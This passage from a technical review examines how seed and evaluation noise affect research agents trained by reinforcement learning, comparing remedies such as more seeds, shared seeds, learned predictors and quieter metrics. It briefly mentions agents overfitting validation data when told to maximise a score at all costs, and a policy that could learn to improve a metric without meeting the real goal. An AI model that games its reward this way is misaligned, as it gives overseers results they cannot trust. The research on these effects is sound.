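| Method | Experiments | Best result (bits per byte, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93 | 2.791 |
| Language model without reinforcement learning | 88 | 2.734 |
| Language model with reinforcement learning | 101 | 2.681 |

The trained agent beat the untrained one by 0.053. That lead is only 1.4 times the spread between seeds in the Mac mini runs described earlier, but about 76 times the spread in the ten-minute contest entry. The trained agent also ran more experiments. One night of results isn't enough to tell how much of the lead came from learning and how much from luck or extra attempts.

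### Evaluation noise mistaken for overfitting

Research agents that search without updating any weights also depend on reliable scores. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied why such agents sometimes stop improving, or get worse, during long searches on Kaggle contests. They argue that the cause was noise in the evaluation. Earlier researchers had blamed overfitting, in which repeated use of the same validation data leads the agent to solutions that suit only that data.

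In the earlier setup, each agent chose its own validation data and reported its own score. AIRA2 instead divides the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final solution. A separate program calculates the scores, and the agent never sees the labels of the two smaller parts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the system on 30 contests with and without this procedure, three times each. They reported results as percentile ranks, where 100 would mean first place among the contest's entrants.

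| Search time | With fixed, hidden evaluation | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives the gains at 24 and 72 hours as 13.0 and 18.4 points, but its table gives different figures. The benefit is large by either set, and the standard errors of 3.4 to 4.3 points per result are too small to explain it. Most of the gap already existed after three hours, so a decline late in the search can't be the main cause. The version without the new procedure lost only 0.5 points between 24 and 72 hours.

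To check for overfitting, Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final solution in two ways, once with the data that had guided the search and once with data the search had not used. The results were nearly the same, and performance on the real test kept rising under both methods. If the agent had been memorising quirks of the search data, choosing by that data should have done worse over time.

This is good evidence against overfitting in AIRA2, but it doesn't show that noise caused the earlier problems. The new procedure fixed the data split, hid the labels, took the scoring away from the agent and reserved separate data for the final choice. Any of these changes could have produced much of the gain. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an error that was systematic, unlike a lucky data split: a bug in an agent's evaluation code gave perfect scores and ruined the rest of the search.

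The result is also weak evidence about the effect of random seeds. With a fixed split, every solution uses the same examples, so luck in choosing those examples largely cancels when the system compares two solutions. Luck in training remains, because the procedure doesn't retrain each solution with several seeds. The remaining errors did little harm to the final choice, since picking the solution that did best on the test would have gained only about 4 percentile points. That figure doesn't include improvements the search missed because an unlucky score led it elsewhere.

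In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) provide separate evidence that research agents overfit less than one might fear. They had an agent develop models for eight datasets, then summarised its strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent given only this prompt, with no access to the validation data, largely matched the original performance. The fresh agent had to train its own model, so it should usually have fallen short if the original result had been only a lucky seed.

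In another test, Bertran and colleagues told the agent only whether each model beat the best so far. This agent did at least as well as one that saw the full scores. Their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, which kept sampling noise low, and they didn't vary the noise from training. The agents could still overfit when they had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. In that setup, validation results were more than 10% better than results on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

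Gao and colleagues deal with training noise more directly. Their system estimates σ from repeat runs of the same program and reruns any apparent improvement smaller than twice the spread across seeds before accepting it. The system doesn't train a policy, so the work shows how an agent can use a noise estimate but not how noise affects reinforcement learning.

### The earlier experience of architecture search

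Before language models could propose research ideas, researchers used reinforcement learning to design neural networks. In 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le trained a policy to write descriptions of networks, using each network's accuracy after training as the reward. Many other methods of neural architecture search followed. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search was competitive with leading methods, which raised doubts about how much the more elaborate methods had learned from their results.

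Noise is one possible reason. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) trained 500 network designs with five seeds each and found an average standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points in accuracy. This variation was small, but the best designs were so close in accuracy that one run of each was not enough to rank them correctly. *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search* (2022) found a similar problem with networks that outline organs in medical scans. Among the top fifth of designs, the rankings from two seeds had a correlation below 0.1.

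Simple methods still do well with today's agents. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. An agent that just keeps any change that improves the score averaged an improvement of 0.192 on their scale, while the best agent, which uses an elaborate tree search, averaged 0.193. They relate these results to how often small changes help on a given task. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

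### Changing the noise while keeping the ideas the same

The most direct test of the theory would keep the true quality of every idea fixed, change only σ, and measure how well the agent learns. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, White, Nolen and Savani (2020) did this for search algorithms, using a public collection of 15,625 network designs, each already trained with three seeds. The normal version of the task scores a design by one of its three runs. The less noisy version averages all three, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise by about 42%.

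White and colleagues then ran a hill-climbing search from every design. At each step, the search moves to the best design that differs from the current one in one operation, and it stops when none of these is better than the current design.

| Scores | Designs where the search can get stuck | Searches that reach the best-scoring design |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One run | 55 | 6.7% |
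| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7% |

With random scores, each design has a 1/25 chance of beating all 24 of its neighbours. This predicts 625 places where a search can get stuck, which matches the last row. Seed noise also creates such places by giving a mediocre design a better score than any of its neighbours. The last column understates the damage from noise, because the best-scoring design in the noisier versions may not truly be the best.

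White and colleagues added adjustable noise to predicted scores for a much larger set of designs. Without noise, hill climbing beat every other method they tested, including Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results. At the normal noise level, the two did about equally well. Some of the advantage of complicated search methods may therefore come from coping with noise.

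Dushatskiy and colleagues reduced the noise by training each design more times, without raising the total number of trainings. The table shows results for one of their search algorithms on prostate scans, with 3,000 trainings per search. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well the predicted outline overlaps the correct one. They also repeatedly compared two designs whose true scores differed by about 0.01, to see how often each method ranked them correctly.

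| Trainings per design | Designs tested | Pair ranked correctly | Score during search | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 17 of 30 times | 0.777 | 0.719 |
| 5 | 600 | 21 of 30 | 0.728 | 0.722 |
| 15 | 200 | 29 of 30 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

The search overestimated its results the most when it trained each design only once, reporting 0.777 for designs that scored 0.719 after retraining. The winner's curse explains some of that gap, but the single validation set may also have contained easier scans. Training each design five times produced slightly better designs, while training each fifteen times produced slightly worse ones, probably because the search could then test only 200 designs. The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the advantage of five trainings over one was statistically significant for only one of the four search algorithms.

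Researchers have also varied the noise in searches guided by language models. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) has a language model rewrite programs that pack items into bins, and scores each program on small random samples from 200 test problems. Changing the sample size changes the noise but not a program's average score over all 200 problems. The study recorded its predictions before running the searches. *LLEMA* (2025) added random errors to every predicted property in a search for new materials. The search still found largely the same candidates, and 141 of the 150 checked with detailed physics calculations met the requirements. The language model's existing knowledge of chemistry may have made up for the errors. The study tried only one noise level.

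In all these experiments, the system that proposes ideas stays fixed, so a lucky result can't change its weights. There is no known comparable experiment with a research agent trained by reinforcement learning, though one may exist. Such an experiment would take little compute if it used the same stored results as White and colleagues. A language model could learn to choose among the 15,625 designs, with each design's average result treated as its true quality and a known amount of random noise added to every reward. Several training runs at each noise level would show how often noise leads the policy to a worse design.

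## Getting more signal from the same compute

The number of runs needed to compare two ideas grows as σ²/Δ², so halving the noise σ helps as much as quadrupling the compute. The lower bounds described earlier apply to every method, but a developer can reduce the σ in them or use the same runs more effectively. Each way of doing this has a drawback and stops helping beyond some point.

### More ideas or more seeds

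With 100 runs per update, a developer could try 100 ideas once each, or 10 ideas with 10 seeds each and reward each idea with its average result. Averaging m runs cuts the noise variance in an idea's reward from σ² to σ²/m. With N ideas, the variance of the update is then proportional to (τ² + σ²/m)/N.

Let c_a be the cost of producing an idea, including the code and the policy's own computation, and let c_s be the cost of one run. An idea with m seeds costs c_a + m·c_s, so a fixed budget pays for a number of ideas N proportional to 1/(c_a + m·c_s). The variance of the update is therefore proportional to

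(τ² + σ²/m)(c_a + m·c_s).

Multiplied out, this has two terms without m, one term mτ²c_s that grows with m, and one term σ²c_a/m that shrinks. The total is smallest when the growing and shrinking terms are equal, which happens at

m = √(σ²c_a/τ²c_s).

In the running example, m is about 1 when producing an idea takes a tenth as much compute as a run, and about 3 when it takes as much compute as a run. The exact choice of m isn't critical. In the second case, reaching the same precision takes 29% more compute with one seed per idea than with three, and 23% more with ten than with three.

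If generating ideas took no compute, running each idea once would be best, however large σ was. Plain policy gradient sums the contributions of all the ideas in a batch, so noise cancels just as well across runs of different ideas as across repeats of the same idea. Unlike a repeat, a new idea also averages out the randomness in which ideas the policy proposes. Repeats become more useful as the policy's proposals become more alike. At τ = 0.1, the best number of seeds is about 3 even when generating an idea takes only a tenth as much compute as a run.

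In most research training, generating ideas probably takes less compute than testing them. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* that a GPU can generate many proposals at once, while every experiment needs its own machine time. Training their 4-billion-parameter agent on Kaggle contests took 883 GPU-hours with real experiments and 269 when a language model predicted the results instead. Generating ideas and updating the policy therefore took at most 269 GPU-hours, and the experiments took at least 614. This means c_a/c_s is at most 0.44, and m is at most about 2 for the running example's noise.

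When experiments are short, running several seeds per idea can be better than running one. In the system of Gao and colleagues, a five-minute training run on a single GPU took 9.7 minutes in total because the agents also had to think. If the GPU sits idle while they think, each idea takes up nearly as much GPU time as a run, and three seeds per idea would be reasonable. If the GPU runs another experiment instead, the thinking takes up almost no GPU time, and single runs are best again.

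A few extra seeds can be worthwhile with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the reward noise is skewed, this division biases the average update. Averaging several runs before dividing reduces the bias by making the noise smaller and more symmetric.

### When only the best idea is kept

A search that keeps only the winner can't rely on luck cancelling between ideas, so it benefits more from repeats. With K ideas and m seeds each, the winner's expected true lead over the average proposal is

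z_K · τ²/√(τ² + σ²/m),

where z_K is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve. The table spends 100 runs in different ways, using the running example and treating ideas as free.

| Ideas | Seeds per idea | Winner's true lead (points) | Variance of a policy-gradient update, relative to single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.31 | 1.33 |
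| 10 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.28 | 2.57 |

Running ten seeds per idea increases the winner's true lead by nearly half but makes policy-gradient updates much noisier. With 20 seeds per idea, the search covers too few ideas to find a very good one.

Repeating only the promising results takes less compute than repeating everything. Gao and colleagues' system reruns changes with gains below 2σ and accepts them only if both runs beat the current best. If the current recipe's true average is known, a change that does nothing passes 26% of the time instead of 50% and needs about half an extra run on average. However, a change truly worth 0.3σ also passes less often, 40% of the time instead of 62%.

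The system fixes its estimate of σ after five pairs of runs. The true σ could be about 0.6 to 2.5 times that estimate, so a threshold set at twice the estimate could be between 0.8 and 3.2 times the true σ.

### Evolutionary search with noisy scores

Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied the same choice for decades. Their algorithms use the best solutions of each round as parents of the next. In a survey of evolutionary search under uncertainty, Jin and Branke (2005) describe averaging several evaluations of each solution as a common response to noise. *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) also mentions the main alternative, a larger population, which Dirk Arnold and Hans-Georg Beyer proposed.

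Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, showed that less accurate evaluations can make the search more efficient, because the algorithm can then try more candidates. They supported the analysis with a case study on aligning digital images. Their result agrees with the policy-gradient formula when new candidates take little compute to produce. An algorithm that keeps many parents also averages out some of the evaluation noise, although it still favours candidates that scored well by luck.

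Searches with small populations need more repeat evaluations of each candidate. *Noisy Optimization* (2014) tested an algorithm that keeps the best two of four new candidates per round, on a 15-dimensional problem with a budget of 500,000 evaluations. The median result was best with 12 evaluations per candidate, but the mean was best with 20, because a few searches went badly wrong even with 16. The noise in that test problem shrinks as the search approaches the optimum. Since seed noise generally doesn't shrink as recipes improve, a research agent would need more repeats as the remaining gains got smaller.

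Too many repeated evaluations can also slow the search. Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) studied a simple algorithm in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*. It keeps one string of zeros and ones and tries to lengthen the unbroken row of ones at its start. As the number of evaluations per string increased, the time to find the best string fell from exponential in the string's length to polynomial, then became exponential again. They also constructed problems on which every fixed number of repeats fails but a larger population succeeds. On another artificial problem, neither a fixed number of repeats nor a larger population worked, but adapting the number of repeats during the search did.

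### Giving every idea the same luck

Repeats average luck out. Another approach is to give every idea in a comparison the same luck, so that it cancels. Write the result of a run as

r = μ(a) + u + v,

where u is the luck that a seed gives to every idea and v is the luck specific to this idea on this seed. Let ρ be the share of the noise variance that comes from u. If A and B run on the same seed, u appears in both results and disappears from the difference, whose variance falls from 2σ² to

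2(1 − ρ)σ².

GRPO also cancels u when it subtracts the group's mean, because u is part of every reward and therefore part of the mean. The number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the running example needs 88 runs of each idea instead of 175, with no extra compute. Simulation researchers call this method common random numbers and have used it since at least 1953.

In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) tested the method on a language-model agent with 2 billion parameters. The agent handles customer requests in a simulated office, using tools that look up orders, issue refunds and so on. GRPO compares eight attempts at each request. In one set of experiments, each tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, and in another, the grader rejected 10% of correct results. Paired training gives all eight attempts the same faults or grading error, while ordinary training draws them separately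 for each attempt. Each fault is tied to a particular event, such as the second lookup of a certain order, so attempts that take different steps still share it.

Before training, 33–38% of the variance in rewards for a given request came from the tool faults. Sakib calls this fraction the luck share. Pairing removes this variance from comparisons within a group. At eight checkpoints from two of the training runs, pairing reduced the variance of the gradient by 40–63% under tool faults and by 21–30% under grading errors.

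The benefit for learning was less clear. Sakib's preregistered criterion for each type of noise was that the success rate averaged over training had to rise by at least 3 percentage points, with an increase in each of the three seeds.

| Noise | Average gain from pairing | 95% interval | Gain on every seed? | Final success, paired and ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.037 | −0.004 to 0.078 | No (one seed lost 0.002) | 66.8% and 61.8% |
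| Grading errors | 0.003 | −0.029 to 0.033 | No | 89.4% and 88.0% |

Both criteria failed. Under tool faults, final success was higher with pairing on all three seeds, which suggests a real benefit, but three seeds are too few to establish one. Lower gradient variance doesn't guarantee faster learning either. The training run that lost 0.002 was one of the two with a large measured reduction in variance.

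Sakib also gives an example in which pairing makes the gradient noisier. A policy picks a right or a wrong option with equal probability and makes eight attempts, and the grader rejects right answers 10% of the time. Sharing the grading error reduces the variance of reward differences by 9% but makes the variance of the gradient 2.2 times as large. Without grading errors, updates in this example are nearly the same from group to group. Separate errors weaken an update slightly, but a shared error sets all eight rewards to zero and removes the update entirely, which adds more variance even though it happens only occasionally.

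Luck that adds the same amount to every result can't cause this problem. It cancels out of every advantage, so sharing it only reduces variance. But a seed that makes every run in a group diverge would remove that group's signal, just as the shared grading error does.

### Whether a seed favours every recipe

For training experiments, the gain depends on ρ, which is probably small. Sharing seeds did not reduce the noise in Reveron-Fonseca's comparison, and training is so unstable that changing the recipe probably also changes the random part of the result, even with the same seed. Small changes that take effect only late in training may be an exception, since the two runs are identical until then.

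No known study has measured ρ across a wide range of training recipes. A developer can estimate it by running two recipes on the same seeds and correlating the results. Even with 30 seeds the estimate is rough, because two recipes whose true correlation is zero would often show a correlation as large as 0.2 or 0.3 by chance.

Other sources of luck are easier to share. Two recipes tested on the same questions will tend to miss the same hard ones, so comparing their scores cancels much of the luck in which questions were chosen. The same applies to the split between training and validation data. When the reward is a program's running time, timing both programs on the same machine cancels differences in machine speed that affect both equally.

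Ideas within a group can share a seed, but each group should get a new one, just as each group in Sakib's paired training got new faults. Using one seed for all of training makes the luck in v permanent on hardware that reproduces results exactly. With 100 ideas from the running example and ρ = 0, even unlimited training on one seed would settle on an idea that is truly only about 0.22 points better than average, whereas training with fresh seeds could eventually find the idea that is 0.75 points better.

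### Predicting results instead of running experiments

A model fitted to single runs of many different ideas can average out luck. With ordinary least squares, the average variance of the n fitted values is dσ²/n, where d is the number of fitted weights. In the earlier example with 20 optional changes to a recipe, the model has 21 weights, one for the baseline and one for each change. With 350 runs, the average variance is 0.06σ², so a prediction is on average about as precise as the mean of 17 runs of the same recipe. If the effects of the changes aren't additive, however, more runs won't remove the resulting error.

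Architecture search used such predictors before language-model agents existed. The 2020 paper *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* introduced NAS-Bench-301, which replaces training with predictions from models fitted to tens of thousands of trained networks. The paper found that a predictor fitted to single runs could estimate a design's average accuracy better than one real run of that design.

When experiments are noisy, even a weak predictor of an idea's quality can be useful. The correlation between an idea's true quality and the result of one run is τ/√(τ² + σ²), or 0.29 in the running example. A predictor with a higher correlation than that ranks new ideas better than running each of them once. If τ were three times σ, the predictor would need a correlation above 0.95 to do so. The size of a predictor's error is a poor guide to its usefulness, because a predictor that gives every idea the average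 score is typically off by only 0.3 points, much less than a single run, but can't tell ideas apart.

A predictor's errors are also more dangerous than seed noise because they are systematic, and the predictor may be least reliable on the unfamiliar ideas that training leads to. Yang and colleagues model the predicted reward as the real score plus a bias and random noise. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the remaining gap to the best policy is at most the sum of three terms. The first shrinks with training, the second is proportional to the square of the largest bias, and the third is proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the updates. Lowering the learning rate therefore reduces the effect of noise but not of bias.

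Their method therefore runs real experiments for about 10% of the groups. It uses the results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones, and gives those groups more weight in the update. The predictor is an untrained copy of the same language model as the agent, so the agent can't gain by learning from a stronger model. The table gives percentile ranks on two sets of contests that the agents had not trained on.

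| Agent | Rewards in training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Real experiments | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| 4B | Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
| 4B | Predictions corrected with real experiments | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
| 9B | Real experiments | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| 9B | Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| 9B | Predictions corrected with real experiments | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

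Mixing real and predicted rewards without correcting the predictions gave lower scores than real experiments alone in all four comparisons. Converting the scores helped more than reweighting the groups, which fits the theory that bias does more harm than noise. The method saved at least two thirds of the GPU time. Its lead of 1.2 to 3.1 points over training on real experiments is less certain, because the main results don't show how much scores vary when training is repeated.

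The theory treats the result of a real experiment as the truth, which is a problem when results vary with the random seed. The method gives each real group about twice the weight of a predicted one at first, and more if predictions and results later diverge. But if they diverge because of seed noise, a good prediction of the average result is more reliable than the real result, and the real groups should get less weight. Running a few recipes several times with different seeds would show how much of the disagreement is due to seed noise.

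### Quieter metrics

Changing how the experiment is scored can reduce noise without more training runs. *Signal and Noise*, from the Allen Institute for AI, compares benchmarks by their signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the largest difference between any two models' scores, and the noise is the standard deviation of scores over the last checkpoints of one training run, each divided by the average score. The researchers used 25 training datasets and checked whether small models ranked them in the same order as models with about a billion parameters. Across benchmarks, this agreement correlated with the signal-to-noise ratio at 0.79, while the signal or the noise alone predicted it poorly.

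The most effective change was to replace accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. A small model may solve almost no math problems, so its accuracy provides little information, but the probability it gives to correct solutions can still rise as its training improves. The last two columns show how often models with 150 million parameters ranked a pair of datasets correctly.

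| Benchmark | Ratio with usual score | Ratio with bits per byte | Pairs correct, usual score | Pairs correct, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

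If the ratio of true effects to seed spread improved as much as it did for GSM8K, the number of runs needed would fall by a factor of about 34. This is a rough estimate because the study measures noise between checkpoints. In its tests, benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also had more seed noise, but the two amounts may differ.

Two other changes brought smaller gains. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% on the 30-benchmark average. This requires a few more evaluations and can't remove luck that affects a whole training run. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised the share by 2.6 points. Some of that gain may be luck if the same models' scores were used both to choose the subjects and to measure the improvement.

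A less noisy metric helps only to the extent that it measures what the developer wants. Bits per byte made some predictions worse. On SQuAD, a reading test, the error in extrapolating from small models to one with 13 billion parameters rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. A policy rewarded with bits per byte could also learn recipes that make the reference solutions more probable without helping the model solve more problems. Even so, an imperfect metric can be better than a noisy one. In the running example, choosing the best idea by a noiseless metric that has a 0.5 correlation with true quality would achieve half the possible gain, compared with 29% from single runs of the right metric.

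On the nanoGPT task, the reward for failed runs matters more than the metric, since failures cause most of the variance. A failed run gets zero. Raising that to 0.25, the reward for a loss of 4, would reduce the variance from failures by a factor of about 29. It would also weaken the incentive to write code that runs, and a run that finished with a loss above 4 would earn less than one that crashed.

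### Slower updates, larger batches and undivided advantages

The remaining remedies limit how much the noise in each result affects the policy, without reducing the noise itself. A lower learning rate reduces the risk of lock-in but requires proportionally more experiments. Lowering the rate stops helping once it is too low for the policy to learn much within the budget.

Larger batches shorten training without reducing the number of experiments, provided that the learning rate rises in proportion to the batch size. In the running example, the average path to 95% at η = 0.15 takes 276 experiments. At 25 minutes each, these would take almost five days on one eight-GPU machine, or about seven hours in batches of 16 on 16 such machines.

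Leaving out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation requires no extra experiments. Li and colleagues found that this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 3.5 and 5.3 points with two rewards that also favoured varied answers, in addition to the gain with ordinary rewards described earlier. Without the division, the developer has to choose a learning rate that suits the units of the reward. Little else changes on a single task without failed runs.

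When training covers many tasks, a developer can also skip those whose rewards hardly vary. Wang and colleagues found that this made each update 26–41% faster on the Sokoban puzzle and raised the success rate by 3 to 9 points. The method fails when seed noise is strong. Suppose ideas differ by τ = 0.3 on one task and not at all on another, and the seed noise σ is 1 on both. With eight runs per task, the first task has the higher measured reward variance only about 54% of the time.

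### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it costs | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ideas with one run each | Luck in the average update | The cost of producing ideas | Ideas cost as much as runs, or hardly differ in quality |
| More seeds per idea | Noise in each idea's reward | Fewer ideas for the same compute | Beyond √(σ²c_a/τ²c_s) seeds for policy gradient, later if only the best idea counts |
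| Rerunning promising results | False improvements | About half a run per useless change | It also rejects many small real gains |
| One seed per group, new for each group | Luck common to all ideas | Almost nothing | Different recipes don't share a seed's luck |
| Learned predictor | Number of real runs, and luck through pooling | Errors that repeat, and some real runs to correct them | Single runs are already accurate, or the ideas are unfamiliar |
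| Quieter metric | Noise in each result | Possible mismatch with the real goal | The policy improves the metric but not the goal |
| Lower learning rate | Risk of lock-in | Proportionally more experiments | The budget runs out before the policy learns |
| Larger batches, with a higher learning rate | Waiting time | More machines at once | Single updates become too large |
| Undivided advantages | Full-size updates from groups that differ only by luck | A learning rate fitted to the reward's units | Training uses a single task without failures |
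| Skipping tasks with low reward variance | Updates with little signal | Discarded results | Most of the variance is seed noise |
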